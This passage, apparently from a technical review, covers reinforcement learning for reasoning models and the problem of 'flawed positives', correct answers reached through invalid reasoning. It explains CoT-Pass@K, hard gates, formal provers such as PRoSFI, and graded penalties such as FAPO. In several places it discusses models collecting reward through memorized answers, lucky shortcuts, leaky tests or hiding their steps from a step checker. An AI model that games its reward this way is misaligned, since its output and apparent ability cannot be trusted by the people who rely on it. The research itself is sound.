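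In these made-up numbers, the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the correct answer, $e$, rises from 6 in 86 (7%) to 18 in 58 (31%). This rise would support Ye and colleagues' claim that lucky successes bias training, but it could also have less worrying causes. The worst traces may disappear first, leaving invalid traces with only small slips. Also, a judge that wrongly fails a fixed share of sound traces would keep reporting that share as flawed however much the model improved.

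Ding and colleagues also sorted problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for stages of learning. Flawed positives were most common on problems the model seldom solved and much rarer on those it usually solved. They therefore expect flawed positives to be "stepping stones", which help a model reach its first correct answers and then give way to sound solutions. However, this evidence compares hard and easy problems at a single time, and the share of flawed positives didn't fall in their actual training run.

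### Counting only sound solutions

A common measure of what a model can do is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the correct answer. If $C$ of $G$ sampled traces have the correct answer, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-C}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a trace). The formula is the same as for Pass@K, but with $C$ replaced by $D$, the number of traces that pass both tests. In the first section's group of eight, four traces had the correct answer, and two of those also had sound reasoning. There are 28 ways to choose two traces. Six of these pairs contain no correct answer, so Pass@2 is 22/28, or 0.79. Fifteen pairs contain no trace that passes both tests, so CoT-Pass@2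 is 13/28, or 0.46.

The two measures can differ greatly when a model has many attempts. Mang and colleagues, who call the stricter measure Verified Pass@N, applied both to a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained on answers alone. With 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the standard score was about 58% and the verified score was 26.7%. The verified score barely rose after about 64 attempts.

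This gap is weak evidence of how often training rewards flawed reasoning, because a single lucky attempt out of 1,024 is enough to create it. Answers in this examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of finding the correct one. The gap does show that the standard score is a poor measure of reasoning when K is large.

Researchers disagree about what answer-only training achieves. Several had found that a base model catches up with its trained version if both have enough attempts. They concluded that training only increases how often the model uses solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues reply that when the base model succeeds only after many attempts, it is often lucky. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to find a bound for the diagonal of a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. It assumed that the rhombus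 was a square and placed the point where the diagonals cross on the hyperbola, although the problem puts it at the origin. It still got the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues compared this base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on answers alone. Their judge assessed each trace three times, and they reported separate results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model clearly outscored the base model on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data had been collected.

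The advantage was less apparent on two easier tests, Math-500 and AMC23, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model did not improve. Wen and colleagues suggest that training only on mathematics with whole-number answers didn't prepare it for those questions. The judge also had instructions to look for missing steps, so a base model that skips parts of an argument would score badly even if everything it wrote was true. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from more complete writing.

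### Why answer rewards might favour valid reasoning

The theorem by Wen and colleagues explains how a reward that ignores the steps could still improve them. It starts from the success rates of valid and invalid reasoning, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the share $a$ of valid traces. Subtracting the mean reward from each success rate and dividing by the standard deviation $s$ gives the average advantages in a large group:

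$$A_{\text{valid}} = \frac{(1-a)(\alpha-\beta)}{s}, \qquad A_{\text{invalid}} = -\frac{a(\alpha-\beta)}{s}$$

Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, which they call "logical coherence". They expect this to hold because pre-training has taught models which conclusions usually follow from which arguments. They also expect $\beta$ to fall as training removes misleading associations. If the constant share reported by Ding and colleagues is accurate, $\beta$ rose in that run instead.

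The main weakness of the argument is that $\beta$ is an average over every kind of invalid reasoning. Consider one particular shortcut that succeeds with probability $\beta_h$. By the same calculation, its average advantage is

$$A_h = \frac{\beta_h - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward. Training therefore encourages the shortcut whenever it succeeds more often than the model's average attempt. In the group of eight, where the mean reward is 0.5, a shortcut that works 60% of the time is encouraged. Once the model solves 80% of such problems, the same shortcut is discouraged. This would explain why flawed positives might help a weak model and then disappear, as Ding and colleagues hoped.

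But a shortcut that almost always works never becomes a disadvantage. The clearest example is remembering the answer to a training problem. Mang and colleagues found signs of memorization when they made their model answer without writing out its reasoning. The correct answer was among the model's 64 most likely answers 83% of the time for problems on which its traces had contained miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed positive. They think memorization probably contributes to miracle steps, but their evidence is only a correlation.

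The argument also weakens if valid steps seldom lead to a correct answer. A weak model may take a correct first step and then make a mistake, so the first step earns no more reward than a wrong one would. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that answer-only training can fail to learn even very simple combinations of steps when the base model is poor, because correct intermediate steps don't lead to correct answers often enough.

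### When the answer does not depend on the trace

If a model can answer a question equally well whatever it writes first, $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and both average advantages are zero. Rewarding correct answers then doesn't tend to improve the trace. Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest this is common on some kinds of task.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles or manipulations of grids and numbers, and measured two properties of its reasoning traces. The first is causal importance of reasoning (CIR). To compute it, they cut a trace off at each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full trace. CIR is the average difference, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. A value near 0 means the model had effectively settled on its answer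 before it began to reason.

The other property is sufficiency of reasoning (SR), mentioned in the first section. The researchers delete the final answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

Answer-only training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On one task that required several matrix operations, for instance, accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to a general plan without the intermediate matrices. SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. It fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

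Yu and colleagues then trained the model on the same tasks without letting it reason. On the tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, this model did about as well as the one that wrote traces, averaging 5 percentage points higher in accuracy. On the other tasks, the model that wrote traces was 18 points more accurate. The poor traces therefore occurred mainly on tasks where writing them didn't improve accuracy.

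These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, who tested a model ten times larger on competition problems that are very hard to answer without working them out. Like SR, though, CIR doesn't measure validity, because a valid trace can have a CIR of 0 if the model could already produce the answer without it.

When Yu and colleagues added either measure to the reward, both measures rose and accuracy stayed about the same. Fine-tuning the model on a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning improved its traces more. On eight tasks with very poor traces, 64 examples raised the final SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. With enough examples, accuracy also rose, from around 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63. But the examples also showed the model how to do the tasks, so the accuracy gain can't be attributed to better traces alone.

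### Whether flawed traces harm the learner

One way to test the harm is to deliberately train models on bad traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small models on questions about short texts. One question asks who else employed a man while he was working at a university from 1965 to 1966. According to the text, he worked at a museum from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace gives the question's category (here, one event happens during another) and quotes the relevant fact. An incorrect trace gives the wrong category and an irrelevant fact. The correct answer, "History Museum of Armenia", follows both traces. A third version of each model learned from answers without traces. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new questions.

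| Question set | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

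Correct traces gave higher accuracy than incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and lower accuracy in three. In one of those three, Qwen3-1.7B on bAbI QA, the difference was three questions out of 376. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't reliably produce correct answers. However, in five of the seven comparisons the models did better with no traces than with correct ones, and a task that doesn't benefit from good reasoning provides little evidence about how much bad reasoning harms accuracy.

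The effect on the traces was clearer. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B classified the question correctly 47% of the time after learning from correct traces and 20% after learning from incorrect ones. On bAbI QA, models trained on incorrect traces never quoted the right facts, while those trained on correct traces did so about 25% of the time.

The word problems used by Puduppully and colleagues are a better test, because the longer ones do require step-by-step work. They trained more models on damaged traces with correct answers. For some models, they shuffled the tokens in roughly the first 10%, 30% or 50% of a trace's sentences into an unreadable block and left the remaining sentences intact. For others, they replaced the whole trace with one from a different problem. None of these models ever wrote a valid trace. Their accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

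| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so the lowest scores are close to guessing. Light damage to the traces did not measurably reduce accuracy, even on problems longer than those in training. Heavier damage reduced it substantially, and traces from other problems were worse than no traces. Accuracy seems to depend on how much useful calculation survives in the trace. A typical flawed positive, with one bad step among many good ones, may be closer to the lightly damaged traces than to those from other problems.

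Neither experiment tests errors that teach the model a false rule it could apply elsewhere, such as cancelling digits, and these should worry a developer most. The experiments use shuffled blocks and irrelevant facts, which don't teach such a rule. Both also train the model to imitate fixed examples, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own habits.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of rewarding errors during reinforcement learning. Models wrote short Python programs and were rewarded when the programs passed automatic tests. One group was trained with the original tests, about three per problem, which some wrong programs pass. The other group was trained with a different set of about 100 tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main comparison and the criterion for a harmless result before running the experiment.

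After 400 training steps, the models trained with the stricter tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the new problems. The upper limit of the 95% confidence range was 0.75 points, well below Zhang's criterion of 1.5 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests also stayed flat during training. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes and did not teach the models to exploit the tests.

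Some of the programs that failed the stricter tests were correct, because some of those tests were faulty. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases for the main model and found that 47.57% of the programs were wrong. The answer check had accepted these wrong programs, whereas flawed positives are correct answers with invalid reasoning, so the study bears on flawed positives only by analogy. The analogy is encouraging because rewarding a wrong answer should do at least as much harm as rewarding a correct answer with a bad step. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and training improved them by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so the confidence range still allows for a loss of a quarter or more of that gain.

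Other errors in the reward can seriously harm training. In one experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the answer check accepted numerical answers that were close to the true value. Restricting the accepted range to one side of the true value halved its width, so the check accepted fewer wrong answers at first. But training went worse, apparently because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. For errors tied to a particular behaviour, the harm depended mainly on how often the model already showed that behaviour and how well the behaviour agreed with the true reward.

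This may explain why Zhang found so little harm. In the problem that produced the most rewarded errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to learn. Flawed positives should likewise do little damage when they come from unrelated slips, but they could do much more when they come from a repeatable shortcut, particularly one that works on the training problems and fails elsewhere.

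A preliminary trial by Ding and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that rewarding flawed positives lowers accuracy. They used Qwen3-32B to find flawed positives during training and gave them the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than with answer-only rewards, but ended higher. But the improvement may have another cause. Penalizing flawed traces creates differences in reward within groups where every answer is correct, so the model can learn from problems that would otherwise give it no training signal.

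The first premise therefore holds, although strict judges probably exaggerate the share of flawed positives, especially on easier problems. The second premise holds for trace quality, since models reproduce the defects of the traces they learn from, and answer rewards can leave those defects in place while accuracy improves. The second premise remains unproven for accuracy. Ding and colleagues' trial suggests that accuracy suffers, but the experiments with damaged traces and leaky tests show that models can train on data with many errors and lose little measurable accuracy.

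## Full reward only when the answer and every step pass

The most direct response to flawed positives is to stop rewarding them. Under a hard gate, a trace earns a reward only if it passes both the answer check and the step check:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{all steps valid}]$$

Each bracketed term is 1 or 0, so one failure makes the whole reward 0. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model has to find the area of a circle with radius 2. It uses the circumference formula, 2πr, and gets 4π, which happens to equal the area. This trace gets a reward of 1 under answer-only training and 0 under a hard gate.

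A hard gate with a perfect step check removes the second term from Ye and colleagues' formula for the expected answer-only reward, $a + e(1-a)$. The expected reward is then $a$, the probability of valid reasoning, so a model can't increase it by guessing better.

### What the gate does to the advantages

In the group of eight, only the two sound traces now get a reward. The mean reward falls from 0.5 to 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each sound trace has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each of the other six has −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. The table also shows a harder problem with no sound traces and an easier one with no wrong answers.

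| Problem | Traces | Answer-only advantage | Hard-gate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2 sound | +1 | +1.73 |
| | 2 flawed positives | +1 | −0.58 |
| | 4 wrong | −1 | −0.58 |
| Hard | 2 flawed positives | +1.73 | 0 |
| | 6 wrong | −0.58 | 0 |
| Easy | 6 sound | 0 | +0.58 |
| | 2 flawed positives | 0 | −1.73 |

On the medium problem, the gate works as intended. Only sound traces get positive advantage, and flawed positives become less likely. But the gate gives a flawed positive with nine good steps and one bad one the same reward as a trace that is wrong from the start, so it also discourages the nine good steps.

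On the hard problem, every reward is 0, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard GRPO software then sets every advantage to 0. Answer-only training would have provided a signal from this group, but it would have reinforced only traces with errors. Losing that signal hurts training only if correct answers reached through flawed steps help a weak model learn to reason soundly, as Ding and colleagues suspect.

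The easy problem shows the opposite effect, because the gate can separate sound traces from flawed ones even when all eight answers are correct.

A gate therefore moves the training signal from hard problems to easy ones. If a model answers a hard problem correctly 20% of the time and half of those correct traces contain flawed steps, the gate raises the chance that no trace in a group of eight earns the reward from 17% to 43%. If it answers an easy problem correctly 95% of the time and a tenth of those correct traces contain flawed steps, the gate lowers the chance that all eight earn the reward from 66% to 29%.

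The loss can be much worse when a trace has many ways to fail. If each step independently has a 0.95 probability of being valid, a 10-step trace is fully valid 60% of the time and a 30-step trace only 21% of the time. *SEVA* (2026), which trains models to check claims against sources, argues more generally that a pass-or-fail reward stops working when a model can't reliably produce all the required parts at once. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a response earned a reward only if it met every criterion on a list, and only 21 of 6,000 responses did. The model wrote a group of six responses per question, so at least 97% of the groups provided no signal. Even a response that scored 0.92 on the criteria earned nothing.

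### A gate with a language model as judge

Wang and colleagues tested a hard gate in the February 2026 paper that introduced the PRIME benchmark. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on WebInstruct-verified, a collection of questions with checkable answers. GPT-OSS-120B judged both the answer and the reasoning, and a trace earned a reward of 1 only if both passed. For the control models, the same judge rewarded the answer alone. Training ran for 300 steps with 16 traces per question.

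The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead of GRPO. In PPO, a second model predicts the reward, and the advantage depends on the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. A group of failed attempts can therefore still produce a signal, but it is weak because the second model soon learns to predict a reward near 0 on such problems.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

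| Test | 8B, answer only | 8B, gate | 14B, answer only | 14B, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.04 | 29.64 | 28.85 | 37.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.65 | 22.40 | 21.61 | 30.73 |
| Beyond-AIME | 7.94 | 10.94 | 11.27 | 18.58 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.18 | 45.45 | 45.17 | 50.66 |
| SuperGPQA | 26.91 | 31.00 | 41.26 | 31.60 |
| MATH-500 | 83.20 | 86.40 | 85.00 | 91.20 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.90 | 66.12 | 68.86 | 69.61 |
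| Average | 37.12 | 41.70 | 43.15 | 47.07 |

The gate did better in 13 of the 14 comparisons. For the larger model, it gained 8.29 points on AIME 2024, 9.12 on AIME 2025 and 7.31 on Beyond-AIME, a set of still harder competition problems. One might have feared losses on these benchmarks instead, because the rule withholds rewards on hard problems.

The large exception is SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level questions in many subjects. The 14B model scored 9.66 points lower on it with the gate. The gate itself probably didn't cause the drop, because the same model scored 40.44 on this test when the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. A swing of that size between two similar runs suggests that chance differences in training affect scores a great deal, and the paper gives only one result per setting. Each AIME also has only 30 problems, so a gain of 8.29 points is about two and a half problems.

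Part of the gain may also have come from the gate making the answer check more accurate, rather than from rejecting flawed positives. A judge that reads the reasoning has a second chance to reject a wrong answer that it mistakenly accepted.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training with four other judges and compared the results with each judge's accuracy on PRIME for answer and reasoning together.

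| Judge | Accuracy on PRIME | 8B average | 14B average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.29 | 34.17 | 40.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.23 | 34.40 | 42.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.32 | 37.16 | 42.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.74 | 41.26 | 44.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.64 | 41.70 | 47.07 |

A straight line fits these results closely, with an R² of 0.937 for the 8B model and 0.920 for the 14B model, where 1 would be a perfect fit. If we use the judges' accuracy on answers alone, R² drops to about 0.55 and 0.44, so the ability to judge reasoning seems to matter. But there were only five judges, and the best two are both GPT-OSS models, which may be better judges in ways that PRIME doesn't measure.

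In the table, the two models averaged 37.12 and 43.15 when GPT-OSS-120B checked only answers. None of the three weakest judges produced clearly higher scores, even though two of them were general models that could assess reasoning. For developers with a limited budget, a good answer check may therefore be a better choice than a gate with a poor judge.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the traces improved. There is some reason to doubt it, because under their PRIME instructions a solution that shows no steps can pass. If they used the same instructions in training, a model could have passed the step check by showing less of its reasoning.

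### Giving the judge a full solution

*ContextRL* also used a pass-or-fail rule to train the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL-8B on about 29,000 problems. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-32B, gave a reward of 1 only if the final answer was correct, the reasoning was logical and nothing in it contradicted the image. One failed trace correctly counted four horses in a photograph but overlooked a pale pony on the left and invented a horse behind a fence.

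The main innovation was to give the judge a full reference solution. With it, the judge rejected 82.0% of a set of flawed positives, compared with 50.0% when given only the correct answer. This comparison is biased towards the full solution because the researchers built the set from traces that the judge had already rejected when given the full solution.

Showing the judge the full solution during training raised average accuracy on eight tests from 64.71% to 66.67%. The judge had instructions to check the reasoning in both versions, so this difference measures the effect of giving the judge more information, not the effect of the gate itself. Most of the gain came from two tests, and accuracy on a third, DynaMath, fell slightly.

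*ContextRL* also gives the model another try when every trace in a group fails. The judge writes a report on the mistakes in each failed trace without revealing the answer, and the model retries the problem using its failed attempt and the report. If a new trace passes and doesn't mention the earlier attempt, the researchers remove the report and add the trace to the original group. With eight failures and one successful retry, the retry has an advantage of +2.83 and each failure has −0.35. The researchers then scale these values down so that such groups don't dominate training. About 8.6% of the problems gained a successful trace this way. Without the retries, average accuracy was 1.54 points lower, at 65.13%.

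A separate experiment tested how much flawed positives reduce accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 50,000 of its own traces with correct answers, and varied the share that were flawed from 0% to 30%. At 30%, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 77.0% on MathVista and from 63.05% to 61.29% on We-Math, both tests of visual mathematics. On three tests that depend more on perception, it changed by about half a point or less. If these differences are real, flawed positives reduce accuracy in mathematics, but only slightly at the proportions that occur in practice.

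*ContextRL*, like the study by Wang and colleagues, reports only accuracy for its trained models. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) also measures trace quality in image-and-text models, counting a response as a success only if its answer is correct and its reasoning supports that answer. Answer-only training increased ordinary accuracy but left this stricter score unchanged, at an average of 47.4%. Training in which a judge scored each response averaged 52.3% on the same measure.

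### A gate with a formal prover

A formal prover can replace the judge if the problems are simple enough to state in logic. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use one in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, and call their method PRoSFI. They used ProverQA, a collection of artificial logic problems with premises in both English and formal notation. In one problem, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, Hattie has moral courage, and if Hattie stands up for her principles she gains community respect. The model must decide whether it is true that Hattie does not gain community respect.

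The model first reasons in ordinary language and then writes a structured list of steps. Each entry contains:

- an identifier for the step
- the premises or earlier steps on which it depends (at most four)
- its conclusion in formal notation
- the rule of inference it uses

Here the first step uses the premises about moral courage to conclude that Hattie stands up for her principles. The second combines this conclusion with the remaining premise to show that she gains community respect, so the statement is false. A program turns each entry into a small problem for a prover, which tests whether the conclusion follows from the listed dependencies. The last conclusion must match one of the answer options.

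The reward has four levels, shown here next to the reward for the answer-only control.

| Result | PRoSFI | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step verified | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, some step not verified | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer in the correct format | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Incorrect format | 0 | 0 |

PRoSFI is a softened gate because a flawed positive still earns 0.3. In the group of eight, the sound traces have an advantage of +1.69, the flawed positives −0.20 and the wrong answers −0.74. The flawed positives become less likely, but more gently than under a strict gate. On the hard problem with two flawed positives and six wrong answers, the flawed positives have an advantage of +1.73, the same as in answer-only training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the gap between rewards does not matter when a group has only two reward levels. PRoSFI therefore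 acts like answer-only training on problems where no trace passes, which preserves a training signal that a strict gate would lose.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 769 ProverQA problems whose answer was "true" or "false". They tested it on hard ProverQA problems and on an even harder extra set. In a second experiment, they trained on puzzles about three to seven islanders, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, and tested on puzzles with two to eight. GPT-OSS-120B judged the reasoning. "Soundness" is the percentage of all responses with both a correct answer and valid reasoning.

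| Test | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, PRoSFI | Soundness, answer only | Soundness, PRoSFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, hard | 91.31 | 92.97 | 21.97 | 76.07 |
| ProverQA, extra | 86.96 | 91.94 | 11.87 | 56.10 |
| Puzzles, 2 islanders | 99.63 | 99.75 | 64.81 | 86.56 |
| Puzzles, 5 islanders | 98.13 | 99.63 | 61.75 | 90.44 |
| Puzzles, 8 islanders | 94.25 | 97.38 | 47.94 | 80.94 |

Training with PRoSFI raised soundness sharply without reducing accuracy. On the hard ProverQA problems, about three quarters of the model's correct answers had flawed reasoning after answer-only training, compared with 18% after training with PRoSFI. Before any training, accuracy was 46.0% and soundness was 9.0%, so answer-only training had doubled accuracy.

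These flawed traces can't have been mere guesses. A random guess solves a puzzle with eight islanders once in 256 attempts, yet the traces the judge considered unsound still reached the correct answer about 89% of the time. They must have contained a good deal of correct reasoning, or the model must have worked out the answer without writing all of it down. In a ProverQA example that fits this explanation, the trace moved from "not self-centred" to "selfless", which sounds natural but doesn't follow from the premises. PRoSFI may have taught the model to spell out such arguments more than to find better ones.

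The researchers also checked the judge by hand on ten outputs from each method. They agreed with all its verdicts on the answer-only outputs and found it slightly too strict on the PRoSFI outputs, though five of those ten still contained an invalid deduction. The sample is tiny, but the ordinary-language reasoning can still contain errors because the prover checks only the structured list that follows it.

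### Why complete Lean proofs failed

Chen and colleagues first tried requiring the model to write complete proofs in Lean after its ordinary reasoning. They kept the reward levels and training procedure the same. After training, only 13.77% of outputs on the hard problems and 4.35% on the extra set had both a correct answer and a fully verified proof. They report this measure only for the Lean version, and the answer-only model had no formal steps to verify.

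A model with 7 billion parameters writes Lean poorly, so few of its proofs compiled. Those that did often consisted of one general command, such as "simp", which tells Lean to simplify the statement automatically. Because Lean found these proofs itself, their success didn't show whether the model's written reasoning was valid. The structured list avoids both problems. The model only has to state what each step follows from, and the prover has to confirm each of those claims separately.

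Chen and colleagues write that the Lean version reduced both accuracy and soundness relative to answer-only training. Their results show this only for the extra set, where accuracy fell to 83.15% and soundness to 10.45%. On the hard problems, accuracy was about the same at 92.29%, and soundness was higher at 33.11%. We would expect similar accuracy given the reward levels. When almost no output earns 1.0, most groups contain only rewards of 0.3 and 0.1, so the model in effect learns from answers alone.

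### The same output format for both methods

The output format could explain some of the difference in soundness between PRoSFI and answer-only training, because the PRoSFI model had to list its steps explicitly while the answer-only model wrote free text. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, retrained models with both methods on ProverQA, using the same input and output format. They measured the share of steps that follow from their stated dependencies, and the share that also correctly apply the rule they name.

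With Qwen3-8B, which already answered nearly all the questions correctly, PRoSFI raised the first measure only from 94.2% to 95.1%, but it raised the stricter measure from 82.2% to 89.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B, PRoSFI gave much higher accuracy than answer-only training (59.6% compared with 47.3%), but a smaller share of its steps followed from their dependencies (62.6% compared with 68.1%). The stricter measure was low for both methods, at 15.2% for PRoSFI and 12.5% for answer-only training.

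The gate's effect on reasoning therefore looks much smaller once both models have to list their steps. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because a small improvement per step can greatly increase the share of error-free traces. Zhang and colleagues also reached far lower accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B than the 93% Chen and colleagues reported on hard problems, so Zhang's version of PRoSFI may not have been as well trained.

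Their own method, PROOF-R1, scores each step separately instead of giving the whole trace a single verdict. A step earns a reward if it passes the formal checks, and later steps can't rely on a conclusion that failed those checks. Credit for a correct answer goes only to the steps on which the answer depends. A valid step can therefore earn credit even if another step is wrong, which a hard gate doesn't allow. With Qwen2.5-7B, PROOF-R1 raised accuracy to 62.8% and the share of steps passing the stricter check to 41.2%. On the hard problems, removing the reward for verified steps reduced accuracy from 44.9% to 37.9%, so on this model the step checks improved the answers as well as the reasoning.

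## Reduced reward for a correct answer with flawed steps

A hard gate provides no training signal when a model's only correct answers to a problem come from flawed traces. A graded penalty keeps that signal by paying a flawed positive less than a sound solution but more than a wrong answer:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and all steps are valid} \\ c & \text{if the answer is correct and at least one step is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

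Here $c$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 would give answer-only training, and setting it to 0 would give a hard gate. PRoSFI likewise gives a reward of 0.3 for a correct answer with an unverified step.

With $c = 0.5$, the rewards in the group of eight add up to 3, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.415. The advantage is therefore (1 − 0.375)/0.415 ≈ +1.51 for a sound trace, (0.5 − 0.375)/0.415 ≈ +0.30 for a flawed positive, and (0 − 0.375)/0.415 ≈ −0.90 for a wrong answer. The table also shows the hard and easy problems from the previous section.

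| Problem | Traces | Answer only | Graded penalty | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2 sound | +1 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| | 2 flawed positives | +1 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| | 4 wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| Hard | 2 flawed positives | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 |
| | 6 wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Easy | 6 sound | 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| | 2 flawed positives | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

On the hard problem, the graded penalty, like PRoSFI, has the same effect as answer-only training, and on the easy problem it has the same effect as a hard gate. The value of $c$ matters only when a group contains at least one sound, one flawed and one wrong trace.

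The reduced reward keeps the training signal, but it still makes flawed positives more likely on the medium problem. On the hard problem, it reinforces them as strongly as if nobody had checked the steps, and if they all rely on the same shortcut, the model learns that shortcut.

In theory, partial credit can either help or hinder learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares two ways to reward outputs that should satisfy two constraints. One gives 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gives 1 only if both are satisfied. Sometimes the model learns both constraints faster with the stricter reward. But if it initially satisfies one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit can work even where the stricter reward fails. A weak model that often finds the correct answer but seldom reasons soundly is in a similar position. The comparison is loose, though,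 because a graded penalty gives no reward for valid steps that end in a wrong answer.

### FAPO

Ding and colleagues designed their graded penalty, FAPO (flawed-aware policy optimization), after trying a full penalty. With the full penalty, accuracy rose more slowly at first than with answer-only rewards but ended higher. They concluded that flawed positives help a model early in training and hold it back later. Valid solutions wrongly flagged as flawed may also have contributed to the slow start, since about 15% of Qwen3-32B's flags on FlawedPositiveBench were wrong.

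They therefore wanted a reward that would encourage flawed positives while the model had little else to learn from, and discourage them afterwards. They also needed a faster judge than Qwen3-32B, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter one on about 85,000 solutions. It scored an F1 of 89.4% on FlawedPositiveBench, slightly above Qwen3-32B's 87.8%.

FAPO gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed positive $1-\lambda$ and a wrong answer −1, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The default is $\lambda = 1$, so the three rewards are 1, 0 and −1. GRPO's advantages don't change if we add the same number to every reward or multiply all of them by the same positive number. These rewards therefore have the same effect as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages in the table above apply to FAPO too.

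We can calculate when FAPO starts to discourage flawed positives. Let $\alpha$ be the share of sound traces in a group and $\beta$ the share of wrong answers, which leaves $1-\alpha-\beta$ for flawed positives. The mean reward is

$$\mu = \alpha + (1-\lambda)(1-\alpha-\beta) - \beta$$

A flawed positive has a negative advantage if its reward, $1-\lambda$, is below this mean. Subtracting $1-\lambda$ from the mean and simplifying gives

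$$\mu - (1-\lambda) = \lambda(\alpha+\beta) - 2\beta$$

This is positive when $\lambda(\alpha+\beta) > 2\beta$. Dividing by $\lambda\beta$ and rearranging gives the condition

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \frac{2}{\lambda} - 1$$

With $\lambda = 1$, training discourages flawed positives once sound traces outnumber wrong answers, regardless of how many flawed positives there are. The group of eight has two sound traces and four wrong answers, a ratio of 1/2, so its flawed positives still have a positive advantage. If three of the wrong answers became sound traces, the ratio would be 5 and the advantage would be negative.

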